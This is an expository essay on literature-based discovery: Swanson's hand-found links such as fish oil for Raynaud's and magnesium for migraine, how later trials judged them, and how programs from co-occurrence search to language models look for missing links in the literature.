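# Undiscovered knowledge in existing literature and data

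## What it means for knowledge to be public but undiscovered

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Some medical researchers had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others had found unusually viscous blood in Raynaud's patients, but nobody had connected the two findings in print. Two years later, as Swanson and Neil Smalheiser recount in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), medical researchers reported the first clinical trial in which fish oil helped.

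Swanson did this by reading. He called his finding *undiscovered public knowledge* and set out the general idea the same year in an essay of that name in the journal *Library Quarterly*. His definition, quoted in the blog post *Columbus and a Sea of Blue Ideas*, is that knowledge is public yet undiscovered when "independently created fragments are logically related but never retrieved, brought together, and interpreted". This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Both fragments are in the library, and anyone who read both could draw the conclusion, but no one has read both.

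Swanson drew on the philosopher Karl Popper to explain how something can be knowledge when no one knows it. Popper's essay "Epistemology without a Knowing Subject" distinguished three worlds. The Society for the Philosophy of Information's *Classic Text in PI Epistemology without a Knowing Subject* (2013) summarizes them as physical objects and states, mental states, and the objective contents of thought (theories, problems and arguments, considered apart from anyone who thinks them). People make the third world, but it has features they never put there. Popper's favorite example was arithmetic, in which people invented counting and then had to discover the prime numbers.

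Swanson treated the scientific literature as a territory of this kind, and argued that no one can know it completely. *What is a related work?*, a philosophical paper on how publications relate to one another, notes that he likened a search of the literature to a scientific theory. A single relevant paper that the search missed shows that it was incomplete, but no number of successes can show that it was complete. The librarian and philosopher Patrick Wilson had presented a similar idea a few years earlier in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* (1977). In his view, the public stock of knowledge is less than the sum of what individuals know, because people never publish much of what they know, but it is also more than that sum, because a discovery can survive for a century in records that no living person has examined.

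Swanson's idea depends very little on Popper's metaphysics. It requires only that texts have implications their readers have not drawn, which hardly anyone would deny. He does take from Popper a practical rule about what counts as undiscovered. Swanson and Smalheiser concede that nobody can tell whether a given connection has ever occurred to someone, so they ask only whether anyone has published it. Someone may therefore already know an "undiscovered" connection. A doctor, for example, may have been recommending fish oil for cold fingers for years without publishing the idea.

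### The record and new observations

Swanson worked from printed articles, mostly from their titles. A computer can also go through stored measurements, so the collection to consider today is larger than his. The *record* is all published text and all stored data on a given date. A *new observation* is any measurement or experiment whose result is not yet in the record.

Reasoning, calculating and reanalyzing old data are not new observations, however much work they take. What counts as new also depends on the date. The result of the fish oil trial was a new observation in 1986 and part of the record a few years later. The record also leaves out a great deal that scientists know. The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes imaginary scientists who are confined to windowless labs and learn about the outside world only from a library of papers. It then lists how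 real scientists differ: they see things they have not read about, they talk to colleagues without writing the conversation down, and some withhold their results for money or national security. An AI that had read the whole record but could make no new observations would be in the position of the imaginary scientists, and how much it could discover is an open question.

### Four situations

Someone who wants the answer to a scientific question, and cannot find it, may be in any of four situations.

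The answer may be in print, but forgotten or never noticed. Smalheiser's example is Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician who in 2014 proved the Gaussian correlation inequality. For any two convex shapes A and B that are both symmetric about the center of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of random points, the inequality is P(A and B) ≥ P(A) × P(B). This means that learning that a point landed in one shape never makes it less likely that the point also landed in the other. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the general statement since the 1970s. Royen put his proof online and published it in the *Far East Journal of Theoretical Statistics*, which few specialists read, and many of the people who would have cared most still thought for some time that the problem was open.

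Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in peas was neglected for longer. Bawden (2004), in *Forgotten and Undiscovered Knowledge*, recalls that Mendel published it in 1866 and that biologists largely ignored it until the turn of the century. Researchers at Indiana University searched 22 million papers for "Sleeping Beauties", studies that suddenly attracted attention after years of neglect, and found dozens, according to Scientific American's *Some of the Best Science Can Slumber for Years*. Often the people who rediscovered them came from another discipline. This kind of search finds only papers that somebody eventually noticed, and it can't distinguish valuable papers that are still neglected from those that deserve to be.

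In a second situation no single paper contains the answer, but several papers between them contain its premises. The fish oil case is the standard example, and a chain of causes is only one form the thing can take. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, listed five:

- a hidden refutation or qualification of a hypothesis
- a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two or more premises
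- the cumulative weight of weak, independent tests
- the solution to an analogous problem
- a hidden correlation between factors

The first of these reduces what people think they know, which is also useful. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one article raises a hypothesis and another has tested it, but no one knows that the two are related.

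Or the answer may lie in stored data that nobody has analyzed with the question in mind. Smalheiser's example is a set of genes for microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. In 2005 Smalheiser and Vetle Torvik reported that some mammalian microRNAs derive from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves into new places in the genome. A genome browser is a public website that maps a genome, with separate rows for genes, repeated sequences and other features. Anyone who opened it at the right spot could have seen a microRNA gene lying inside a repeat. The discovery required noticing and thinking about that pattern, rather than combining statements from two papers.

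Finally, the fact may be nowhere in the record. In 1986 no one had reported how Raynaud's patients fare on fish oil compared with a placebo, so Swanson could not have learned this by reading, and it had to be tested in people.

A researcher who searches and finds nothing can't easily tell whether the search was poor or there was nothing to find. Davies (1990), in *Generating New Knowledge by Retrieving Information*, points out that gaps in databases will hide some undrawn conclusions, and will also make some conclusions look new when an author has already suggested them in a paper the search missed.

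### Why nobody notices

Specialization is the main cause. Scientists cope with a growing literature by dividing it into specialties, which split when they get too big to follow. Swanson and Smalheiser observe that the number of specialties therefore grows while the size of each stays about the same. Each scientist can keep up with a field, but hardly anyone is responsible for the connections between fields. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, which surveys the research that followed from Swanson's idea, also attributes the problem to specialization.

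This problem gets worse as the literature grows, because the number of pairs of topics grows faster than the number of topics. With n topics there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 topics make 499,500 pairs and 2,000 topics make 1,999,000, roughly four times as many. Swanson and Smalheiser argue that the literature cannot, in the long run, outgrow the community that produces it, but the combinations can. If there is one scientist for every topic, each scientist would have about 500 pairs to examine at 1,000 topics and about 1,000 pairs at 2,000 topics. If a connection must also run through a third topic, as fish oil and Raynaud's connect through blood viscosity, then 1,000 topics allow nearly 500 million possible chains.

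These numbers count all the possible pairs and don't estimate how many would be useful. Almost all are surely worthless. Smalheiser and colleagues call the number of possible links "astronomical" and conclude that the real problem is filtering out all but the few that are new, plausible, and interesting enough for a scientist to pursue.

Fields also use different words for the same thing. Geologists who estimate ore grades between boreholes call their method kriging, and machine learning researchers call essentially the same mathematics Gaussian process regression. Someone who searches for one term will miss much of the work that uses the other. Palmer (1996), writing about libraries and cross-disciplinary research, argued that information needs translation as well as transport when it moves between scientific communities.

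Published knowledge can also go unnoticed because it is poorly indexed. Some articles appear in obscure journals or are missing from online indexes. Bawden describes an early-1980s comparison of ways to look up chemical hazards, in which one important piece of information turned up only in an outdated printed reference book that had survived more or less by chance.

Few people look for this knowledge. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) quotes Swanson, who blamed the reward system of science. In his view, it recognizes only the physical world as a source of new knowledge and treats the literature as a "knowledge necrology". Smalheiser and colleagues add that biomedical students are not trained to search systematically for new hypotheses.

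An AI that had read everything would still face the filtering problem, but it would avoid some of the other obstacles. It would have no specialty, and it could learn that kriging and Gaussian process regression are the same thing.

### Hypotheses and findings

"Knowledge" in Swanson's phrase covers two things that differ considerably in value. If A affects B and B affects C, it is reasonable to suspect that A affects C, but it does not follow. The first effect may be too small to matter, or occur only at doses nobody takes. B may be a sign of C rather than a cause. A may also act on C by another route that cancels or outweighs the benefit.

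In one example from medicine, doctors reasoned from two true premises: irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, and certain drugs suppress the extra beats. They concluded that the drugs would save lives and prescribed them widely. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which first reported results in 1989, more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo.

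Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that the point of joining two literatures is to call attention to a link that may be worth investigating, not to "prove" it. Bekhuis likewise insists that independent experiments, such as clinical trials, still have to validate the result. A joined chain is therefore a reason to test the link, and how good a reason depends partly on how surprising the conclusion is. Smalheiser and colleagues see a trade-off in which hypotheses that depart further from what people already know are more interesting but, other things being equal, less likely to be true. For example, if the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids probably help too, but any specialist could have guessed that.

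In mathematics, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from theorems is itself a theorem, and a person or a proof-checking program can check the steps without observing anything. Royen's proof was already valid when few people had read it, and the same is true of the old solutions that people have found to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Existing literature and data can sometimes take a claim a good part of the way from hypothesis to finding, though how far and how often is mostly an empirical question. If one paper contains a hypothesis and another contains a sound test of it, whoever connects them has a result without a further experiment. Similarly, someone who notices on a genome map that a microRNA gene overlaps a repeat has found a fact about the genome, if the map is right, though what the gene does is a separate question. Weak evidence can also add up. Doctors sometimes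 publish similar case reports from settings too different for a conventional meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of comparable studies), but several independent reports ought to count for more than one.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Case reports like Swanson's can establish that undiscovered knowledge exists, but not how much of it there is, because people publish their successes. Controlled experiments on language models can test the narrower question of whether a system that has learned two facts separately will combine them. To measure a success rate on real science, researchers use retrospective tests, which give a system only the literature from before some date and compare its predictions with what scientists published later. However, a system can score well on these tests by guessing what scientists were about to study anyway. Prospective tests, in which someone fixes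 the hypothesis before doing the new work, are slower and rarer but more convincing. Mathematics offers the clearest cases of answers already in print, and searches of archived data can find answers in existing measurements. In medicine, researchers can also compare conclusions from existing patient records with randomized trials of the same treatments to measure how often the records could have replaced the trial. Replication studies are relevant to all these methods because a chain of inference is only as reliable as the findings it starts from. Discoveries that several people made at once give some indirect evidence of whether the necessary knowledge was already available, and economists use models of ideas as combinations of older ideas to study whether growth is limited by the supply of combinations or by the effort needed to work through them. Arguments about how much existing knowledge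 could reveal in principle matter most where nobody has yet run a test.

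## Case reports: the links Don Swanson found by hand

Between 1986 and 1996 Swanson published seven cases, the later ones with Smalheiser, in which separate sets of medical papers together suggested a hypothesis worth testing. Other researchers have since run clinical trials relevant to six of them. The results are more mixed than the usual account of the fish oil case suggests.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

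Nutrition researchers had studied the effects of fish oil on the body, especially those of eicosapentaenoic acid (EPA), one of its omega-3 fatty acids. Other specialists had studied the blood and blood vessels of people with Raynaud's. Swanson noticed that both groups were writing about blood viscosity, platelet aggregation and vascular reactivity. EPA can lower blood viscosity, which is abnormally high in some Raynaud's patients. Fish oil reduces platelet aggregation, the clumping of the cell fragments that start a blood clot, and these clumps can obstruct vessels that are already narrow. Fish oil also reduces vascular reactivity, which is how readily blood vessels tighten, and in Raynaud's patients the vessels of the fingers tighten far too readily in the cold. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

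Three links are better than one because the conclusion can still hold if one of them is wrong. But they are not fully independent, since all three require fish oil to have a large enough effect on circulation in the fingers at a dose people will take.

Swanson also wanted to know whether researchers on each side had read the other side's work. In a November 1985 search, he examined 489 articles and found only four that cited an article in the other group. Swanson and Smalheiser later called two literatures "noninteractive" if neither cites the other and other papers rarely or never cite them together. By that standard, the two groups were almost completely isolated.

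DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah then ran a trial at Albany Medical College, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was taking which. The fish oil capsules supplied about 4 grams of EPA and 2.6 grams of a related fatty acid each day. Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, and others had secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as lupus. At the start and after six, 12 and 17 weeks, the doctors brought on attacks with air and water baths as cold as 10°C and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. Everyone took olive oil for the last five weeks.

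In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 to 46.5 minutes at six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's in whom the doctors had provoked an attack at the start, five of 11 on fish oil had no attack at the six- or 12-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Finger blood pressure in the coldest bath was 32 mm Hg higher in patients with primary Raynaud's on fish oil than in those on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

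This evidence is encouraging but thin. The rise from 31 to 46.5 minutes compares patients with their own earlier results, not with the placebo group. DiGiacomo and colleagues gave a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of five in 11 with one in nine, but Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, gives about 0.16, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. An attack in a laboratory bath also differs from what patients experience over a winter. Even a clear benefit would not have shown that fish oil worked for the reasons Swanson gave, since it might work in some other way.

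In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a letter to the journal that had published one of his papers on the case, Swanson (1989) wrote that the trial supported his main point, that such literatures are potential sources of new knowledge. He relied on a preliminary report from 1988, and the conclusion he quoted from it did not yet restrict the benefit to primary Raynaud's.

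Later reviews have been less favorable. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009), a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, included three trials of essential fatty acids and found no significant differences for any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the 20 trials were negative, of poor quality and done before 1990, so the result reflects a lack of good evidence more than it shows that fish oil fails. ConsumerLab's *Supplements for Raynaud's Phenomenon* still cites the 1989 trial as its one study in favor. In contrast, a 2016 observational study found that people who consumed more fish oil in their diet did not have fewer or shorter attacks, though few diets supply close to the 1989 trial's dose.

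Fish oil has not become a standard treatment for Raynaud's. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* (2024) mentions that fish oil may reduce reactions to cold but lists no principal natural treatment. BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference, advises patients to keep warm and stop smoking, and recommends calcium-channel blockers as the first drugs. These often reduce the frequency or severity of attacks by about 30 percent. For patients whose Raynaud's comes with a connective tissue disease, *Systematic literature review to inform the Portuguese recommendations* (2024) found moderate-quality evidence for calcium-channel blockers and two other drug classes. It judged the studies of non-drug treatments to be small and generally poor.

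### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's second case, published in 1988, has held up better. He found eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine and predicted that magnesium deficiency might contribute to migraine. One connection ran through spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit these waves, which may be involved in migraine attacks. A less direct connection ran through epilepsy. Researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and doctors had noticed an association between epilepsy and migraine. Other connections involved platelets, serotonin, inflammation and calcium channel blockers, drugs that oppose calcium in much the same way as magnesium does.

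Direct evidence from patients came the year after Swanson's paper. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989) used a form of magnetic resonance to measure magnesium in living people's brains and found low levels during migraine attacks. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 groups had either reported magnesium deficiency in migraine patients or seen patients improve on supplements.

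Trials of magnesium supplements had mixed results. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), 81 patients who averaged 3.6 attacks a month took either 600 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. In the last four weeks, the magnesium group had 41.6 percent fewer attacks than at baseline, and the placebo group had 15.8 percent fewer. For the average patient, that is a difference of roughly one attack a month. But in the same journal that year, Pfaffenrath and colleagues reported a trial of a slightly lower dose that found no benefit. Of 69 patients, ten in each group responded, meaning that the duration or intensity of their attacks fell by at least half.

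Doctors now generally consider magnesium a reasonable option supported by modest evidence. In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated it "probably effective" for preventing migraine, though the Academy later withdrew that guideline over the safety of a different remedy, butterbur. A 2018 systematic review by von Luckner and Riederer graded magnesium only "possibly effective". The mechanism Swanson proposed has also become a standard one. *Role of magnesium in the pathogenesis and treatment of migraine* (2009) and *Magnesium in headache* (2011) both describe two of his eleven connections, that a deficiency could promote spreading depression and that it could make platelets clump.

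### Arginine and somatomedin C

In 1990 Swanson proposed a link between arginine, an amino acid found in ordinary food, and somatomedin C, a hormone now better known as insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1). Doctors knew that arginine infused into a vein stimulates the release of growth hormone, which raises somatomedin C. From this and four other associations, Swanson inferred that arginine taken by mouth might also raise somatomedin C. This was of interest because the hormone has several beneficial effects. Swanson and Smalheiser report that medical researchers responded by proposing a clinical trial.

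The weak point in Swanson's inference is the step from intravenous to oral arginine, because the gut and liver break down much of the arginine a person swallows. Two small studies of older people had opposite results. In *Oral arginine-lysine does not increase growth hormone or insulin-like growth factor-I in old men*, Corpas and colleagues (1993) found no rise in either hormone. In *Metabolic effects of arginine in a healthy elderly population*, Hurson and colleagues (1995) gave a much larger dose, 17 grams a day for two weeks, and IGF-1 rose. The inference may therefore hold only at high doses, and a rise in IGF-1 does not by itself show a health benefit.

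### The later hypotheses with Smalheiser

Two of the later cases concerned Alzheimer's disease. Unlike in the earlier cases, researchers had already connected the two topics in each, and Swanson and Smalheiser looked for an intermediate step that nobody had mentioned.

There was already some clinical and epidemiological evidence that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect against Alzheimer's. Swanson and Smalheiser found that it might also make patients' thinking worse, because it appeared to reduce the activity of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that is already in short supply in Alzheimer's patients. They wrote to a neurology journal to warn of this.

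Trials have confirmed neither the hope nor the warning. De Jong and colleagues (2008) gave 51 patients indomethacin or a placebo for a year and found no significant difference in how fast the two groups declined. The indomethacin group did slightly better, if anything, but a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The estrogen hypothesis did worse. Women who took estrogen after menopause had lower rates of Alzheimer's, and nobody knew why. Swanson and Smalheiser proposed several explanations, in particular that estrogen acts as an antioxidant. But in a randomized trial of 120 women who had Alzheimer's, Mulnard and colleagues (2000) found that a year of estrogen did not slow the disease. In a randomized trial of 4,532 women aged 65 or older, Shumaker and colleagues (2003) found that 40 of those taking estrogen with a progestin developed probable dementia, compared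 with 21 on placebo. In a companion trial of estrogen alone, the numbers were 28 and 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some researchers think that estrogen might still help if women start it close to menopause, which these trials did not test. But the most likely explanation is that the women who chose to take hormones were healthier or better off to begin with. If so, Swanson and Smalheiser found a plausible mechanism for an effect that does not exist. Linking papers does not prevent this error, because the literature contains so many plausible mechanisms that some will fit a false finding as well as a true one.

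Their 1994 proposal was vaguer. Magnesium helps regulate the NMDA receptor, through which overexcitation can damage or kill nerve cells, so they suggested that researchers study whether dietary magnesium affects neurological disease. In the largest related test, which used infusions rather than diet, Saver and colleagues (2015) had paramedics start magnesium in 1,700 people with suspected strokes, usually within the first hour or so. The patients were no less disabled three months later. The last of the seven cases, from 1996, linked sleep to phospholipases, a family of enzymes, because several substances that promote sleep also stimulate those enzymes. Swanson and Smalheiser suggested simple laboratory experiments to test the link.

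### Whether anyone already suspected the links

Specialists may already have been close to the ideas in the two famous cases, and for fish oil there is some reason to think they were. In 1985, a year before Swanson's paper, Belch, Shaw and colleagues reported a double-blind study in 21 patients in *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon*. They chose the oil because the body can turn one of its fatty acids into prostaglandin E1, which doctors had been giving Raynaud's patients by infusion. Fish oil contains different fatty acids, but a clinician already giving these patients capsules of one oil could easily have thought of another. The Albany doctors explained their trial by the favorable effect of omega-3 fatty acids on how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood, which is the kind of reason a vascular specialist might come up with unaided.

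At least one of Swanson's eleven connections, the one involving magnesium, was in print three years before he published them. In 1985 the physiologist Burton Altura published "Calcium antagonist properties of magnesium: implications for antimigraine actions" in the journal *Magnesium*. Swanson's own title called the connections "neglected", which is a fairer word than "undiscovered".

Small and Garfield (1989), specialists in citation analysis, also disputed how far apart the fish oil and Raynaud's papers were. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, they thought that Swanson had looked only for short citation paths, and that a third group of papers, on various aspects of blood, might connect the two by a longer chain. They had seen something similar with AIDS. Papers on AIDS and papers on human T-cell leukemia virus formed groups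 several links apart in one year, and the groups merged in a later year, after researchers had discovered that a virus causes AIDS. If Small and Garfield were right, a lack of direct citations does not show that two fields are unconnected. They conceded, however, that allowing longer paths would multiply the number of hypotheses to check.

Swanson answered all such doubts with his rule that only printed evidence counts. The rule is sensible because others can refute a claim of novelty by finding an earlier paper. Altura's paper partly refutes the claim for magnesium. But the rule doesn't settle how much a search of the literature adds. If a few specialists would have tried fish oil within a year or two anyway, Swanson's paper saved little time, even though it was the first in print.

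### Why the cases give no success rate

The cases show that such links exist and that a person can find them by reading. Swanson had trained as a physicist, not a doctor, but he formed a hypothesis about migraine that neurologists later took seriously.

We can't tell from these cases how often Swanson's method works. He published the pairs that looked promising and did not report in them how many others he had considered and dropped. Two good hypotheses out of seven candidates would be remarkable, but if there were several hundred candidates, a well-read doctor might do as well by guessing. The number of successes is also uncertain, because it depends on the standard used. Fish oil counts if any positive trial is enough, but probably only magnesium counts if the treatment must have entered ordinary practice.

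Swanson didn't choose his topics at random either, since he had both Raynaud's and migraine. That gave him a strong motive to read widely about them, and he knew from experience which symptoms mattered and which remedies a patient might be willing to try. Someone assigned a disease from a list would probably do worse. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that recognizing a meaningful connection takes considerable expertise in the subject.

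For a long time there were few other cases to compare with these. The Scientist's *Program Uncovers Hidden Connections in the Literature* reported that biomedical researchers were slow to adopt the approach. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, found the fish oil link again using computer searches, and noted that in ten years no one else had published an experiment that confirmed, contradicted or extended Swanson's work. Later developers mostly tested their programs on the same few links. Bekhuis defended this in 2006, partly by arguing that clinical researchers had independently validated much of what Swanson found. That overstated the evidence even then, since the estrogen trial results were already out and the fish oil result came from one trial of 32 people.

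## How programs search the literature for missing links

Swanson closely examined a few pairs of topics. A program can examine millions once someone has turned his way of reading into a procedure it can follow.

### The ABC model in two modes

Most programs use the *ABC model*. If A affects B according to one set of papers, and B affects C according to another, then A may affect C. In Swanson's second case, A was magnesium, C was migraine, and the B terms included epilepsy and spreading depression.

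In *open discovery* the user supplies only one end of the chain, usually a disease. For migraine, a simple program would work like this:

1. Find the papers on migraine and list the terms that occur in them. These are the B terms.
2. Search the rest of the literature for each B term and list the terms that occur alongside it. These are the possible A terms.
3. Discard any A term that already appears in a paper with migraine.
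4. Rank the rest, for example by how many B terms lead to each one.

Magnesium appears in papers on epilepsy, spreading depression, platelets and several other B terms, so it would rank above a substance that shares only one B term with migraine.

In *closed discovery* the user supplies both ends. The program lists the terms in the magnesium papers and the terms in the migraine papers, and returns the ones they have in common. This suits someone who already suspects a link and wants a mechanism, as Swanson and Smalheiser did with estrogen and Alzheimer's. (Many papers swap the letters and call the starting point A.)

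In *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015) wrote the search as a matrix operation. The matrix M has a row and a column for every term, and a positive number wherever two terms are related. Multiplying M by itself counts the two-step paths between each pair. If magnesium–epilepsy and epilepsy–migraine are both 1, and magnesium–migraine is 0, then M² has a 1 for magnesium–migraine. The candidates are the pairs with a two-step path but no direct link, which are the positive entries of norm(M²) − norm(M), where "norm" turns every positive number into 1.

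These searches produce too many results. When Preiss and colleagues counted two terms as related if they occurred in the same abstract, they found 14.6 billion candidate pairs in papers from 2000 to 2005, even after removing the most common terms and many unhelpful categories.

### Why shared terms mislead

A few terms are connected to almost everything. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) built a network of 112,805 terms and 10.9 million associations from 12.9 million medical records. Terms had about 190 associations each on average, but the distribution was very uneven, and "blood" alone appeared in 17.5 percent of the records. Any term that has appeared near "blood" is therefore two steps from much of medicine.

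A program can find a correct connection through irrelevant terms. In one run, Preiss and colleagues' program connected Raynaud's with fish oil through the terms "patient" and "volunteer helper", but not through blood viscosity.

Ambiguous words cause a different kind of error. Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, give the example of "cold". Mechanical ventilators treat chronic obstructive lung disease, which doctors sometimes abbreviate to COLD, and rhinoviruses cause the common cold. A program that matches only the letters will link ventilators to rhinoviruses.

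The most serious problem is that "is linked to" has no direction. A substance that thickens the blood would share fish oil's B term, blood viscosity, and might make Raynaud's worse, but a program that only counts words can't distinguish it from fish oil. People also confuse the direction. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, reverse it in their summary of the fish oil case, associating Raynaud's with reduced viscosity and fish oil with high viscosity.

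### Filters and statistical weights

The simplest way to handle common words is with a list of terms to ignore. The list for Swanson and Smalheiser's program, Arrowsmith, had grown to about 9,500 terms by 2006. Developers also merge synonyms and restrict the search to certain kinds of term, such as drugs and diseases. Merging "Raynaud disease" with "Raynaud phenomenon" brought blood viscosity back into Preiss and colleagues' results, and restricting the kinds of term removed "patient".

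Filters can also remove good links. When Preiss and Stevenson cut the connections of the most heavily connected terms, they lost all 490 terms that had linked Alzheimer's with estrogen and all 365 that had linked it with indomethacin.

Weighting is gentler, since it moves common terms down the list without deleting them. Wren used *mutual information*, which compares how often two terms occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

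MI(A, B) = log [ P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ]

P(A) is the share of abstracts that mention A, and P(A and B) is the share that mention both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 of a million abstracts mention migraine, 200,000 mention "patients" and 500 mention spreading depression. By chance, migraine would appear with "patients" in 2,000 abstracts and with spreading depression in five. If the actual counts are 2,400 and 150, the ratios inside the brackets are 1.2 and 30. Mutual information therefore ranks spreading depression far above "patients", even though "patients" has a much higher raw count.

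This measures one step of the chain. To score a whole chain, Wren took the smaller of the two ratios, on the principle that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, and averaged the result over all the B terms that A and C share. (He dropped the logarithm so that very common terms would not count against a link.)

The new score favored terms specific to a disease, as intended, but it ranked Swanson's discoveries lower. When Wren ranked the terms related to Raynaud's by the number of shared B terms, fish oil came 1,025th, and with the new score it fell to 1,512th. Magnesium fell from 166th to 458th on the migraine list. The top of that list now held terms that neurologists already know about, such as nausea, dizziness and sumatriptan, a migraine drug.

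Mutual information also overrates rare terms. If a term occurs in only one of the million abstracts, and that abstract happens to mention migraine, the ratio is 100. A significance test such as Fisher's exact test avoids this by giving the probability that an overlap at least this large would arise by chance, which here is one in 100. In *Serial KinderMiner (SKiM) discovers and annotates biomedical knowledge*, Millikin, Raja and colleagues (2023) describe SKiM, a search program that by default requires this probability to be below one in 100,000 at each step.

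### Statements, graphs and embeddings

None of these scores gives the direction of an effect. To find it, a program has to extract statements with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "fish oil reduces blood viscosity". It can then keep only treatments that push B the opposite way from the disease. The most widely used tool for this in medicine is SemRep, which combines rules of grammar with a large medical vocabulary. Preiss and colleagues used SemRep's statements to recover all seven earlier discoveries they tested.

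Extraction tools make mistakes, and the chance of an error grows when statements are chained together. One evaluation found that 55 percent of the statements SemRep extracted were correct, and that it extracted 34 percent of the statements it should have, or 42 percent after corrections to the test. If errors were independent, both statements in a two-step chain would be correct only about 30 percent of the time. Repetition helps, because a well-established fact appears in many papers and the tool needs to extract it only once. But Swanson was often interested in findings that few people had written about.

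A *knowledge graph* joins all the extracted statements into one network of concepts linked by relations. Millikin and colleagues built one from 34 million abstracts, with 376,386 concepts and almost four million relations. To look for a new treatment, a program uses *link prediction*, which scores statements missing from the graph by how well they fit the ones already there.

Many programs give each concept an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar concepts are close together. A well-known method, TransE, also gives each relation an embedding, and adjusts the numbers until the subject plus the relation is close to the object for true statements. The score of a new statement is −‖h + r − t‖, where h is the subject, r the relation and t the object, so a smaller distance means a higher score. In a toy example with two numbers per item, suppose the drug valproate is at (1, 1)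 and epilepsy is at (4, 2). Valproate treats epilepsy, so "treats" should be about (3, 1). If migraine has connections much like those of epilepsy, it may end up at (4, 3). Valproate plus "treats" is then only one unit from migraine, so "valproate treats migraine" gets a good score. Doctors reported a first clinical trial of valproate for migraine in 1988.

Link prediction draws on every connection a concept has, so it doesn't need any single B term. Text embeddings also help when papers use different vocabulary, since two words that appear in similar sentences get similar numbers even if no paper uses both. But a score of −1 gives the user no argument to check, whereas a doctor can look up the claim that both papers discuss blood viscosity. Ranking by similarity also favors conservative predictions, and *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* criticizes most systems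 for finding only incremental discoveries this way.

### Language models that extract, propose and filter

Language models can do each step of this work. They can extract the claims from an abstract, propose a hypothesis directly, and judge hypotheses from other sources.

Proposing directly gets around a limitation of the older methods, which can only output a pair of terms. A scientist wants to know in which patients, at what dose and by what mechanism. Kastrin and colleagues describe SciMON, a system that writes its ideas as full sentences and revises them until they differ enough from published work. Early language models nevertheless tended to offer well-established ideas, and *FIG-MAC* (2026) still lists biased retrieval of papers as a limit on the novelty and validity of what newer systems propose. (Whether a model can join two facts that it learned separately, with neither paper in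 front of it, is a question for controlled experiments.)

Another approach is to train a model on chains of reasoning. Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HypER*, trained a small model to distinguish a sound sequence of papers, each building on the one before, from a sequence with irrelevant papers added. Its score, which counts both misses and false alarms, rose by 22 percentage points on that task. Its hypotheses improved much less, from 0.305 to 0.327 on a measure of how well the evidence supported them. The training labels were also unreliable, since they came from a larger model that agreed with experts only about 63 percent of the time.

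*SKiM-GPT* (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025) combines the older co-occurrence search with newer language models. The search might look for genes that connect a disease with existing drugs. The user then writes a template for the hypothesis, such as "this drug treats this disease through its effect on this gene". A small language model discards abstracts that are irrelevant to the hypothesis, including those where an abbreviation has the wrong meaning. For example, "AHR" can mean a gene (the aryl hydrocarbon receptor) or a statistic (the adjusted hazard ratio). A large language model then uses the remaining abstracts to score the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported), with reasons and references.

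Freeman and colleagues compared these scores with those of four computational biologists on 14 hypotheses. The model's median score pointed in the same direction as the human median for 13 hypotheses without the relevance filter and for all 14 with it. All four biologists were co-authors, and a co-author chose the hypotheses to cover the whole range of scores. The test shows that the model reads abstracts much as a biologist does, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses it scored favorably are true.

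In another test, the researchers gave the model fake abstracts reporting that approved breast cancer drugs do not work. Its output followed the abstracts rather than what it had learned in training. This is right for a tool meant to summarize evidence, but it means false findings in a paper will make the score wrong.

Each person took about 8.4 hours to read 159 abstracts, at an estimated cost of $337, while SKiM-GPT took 14 minutes and cost $8.62. At about five cents an abstract and ten abstracts per hypothesis, evaluating a million hypotheses would still cost roughly half a million dollars, so it makes sense to narrow them down with a cheaper statistical search first.

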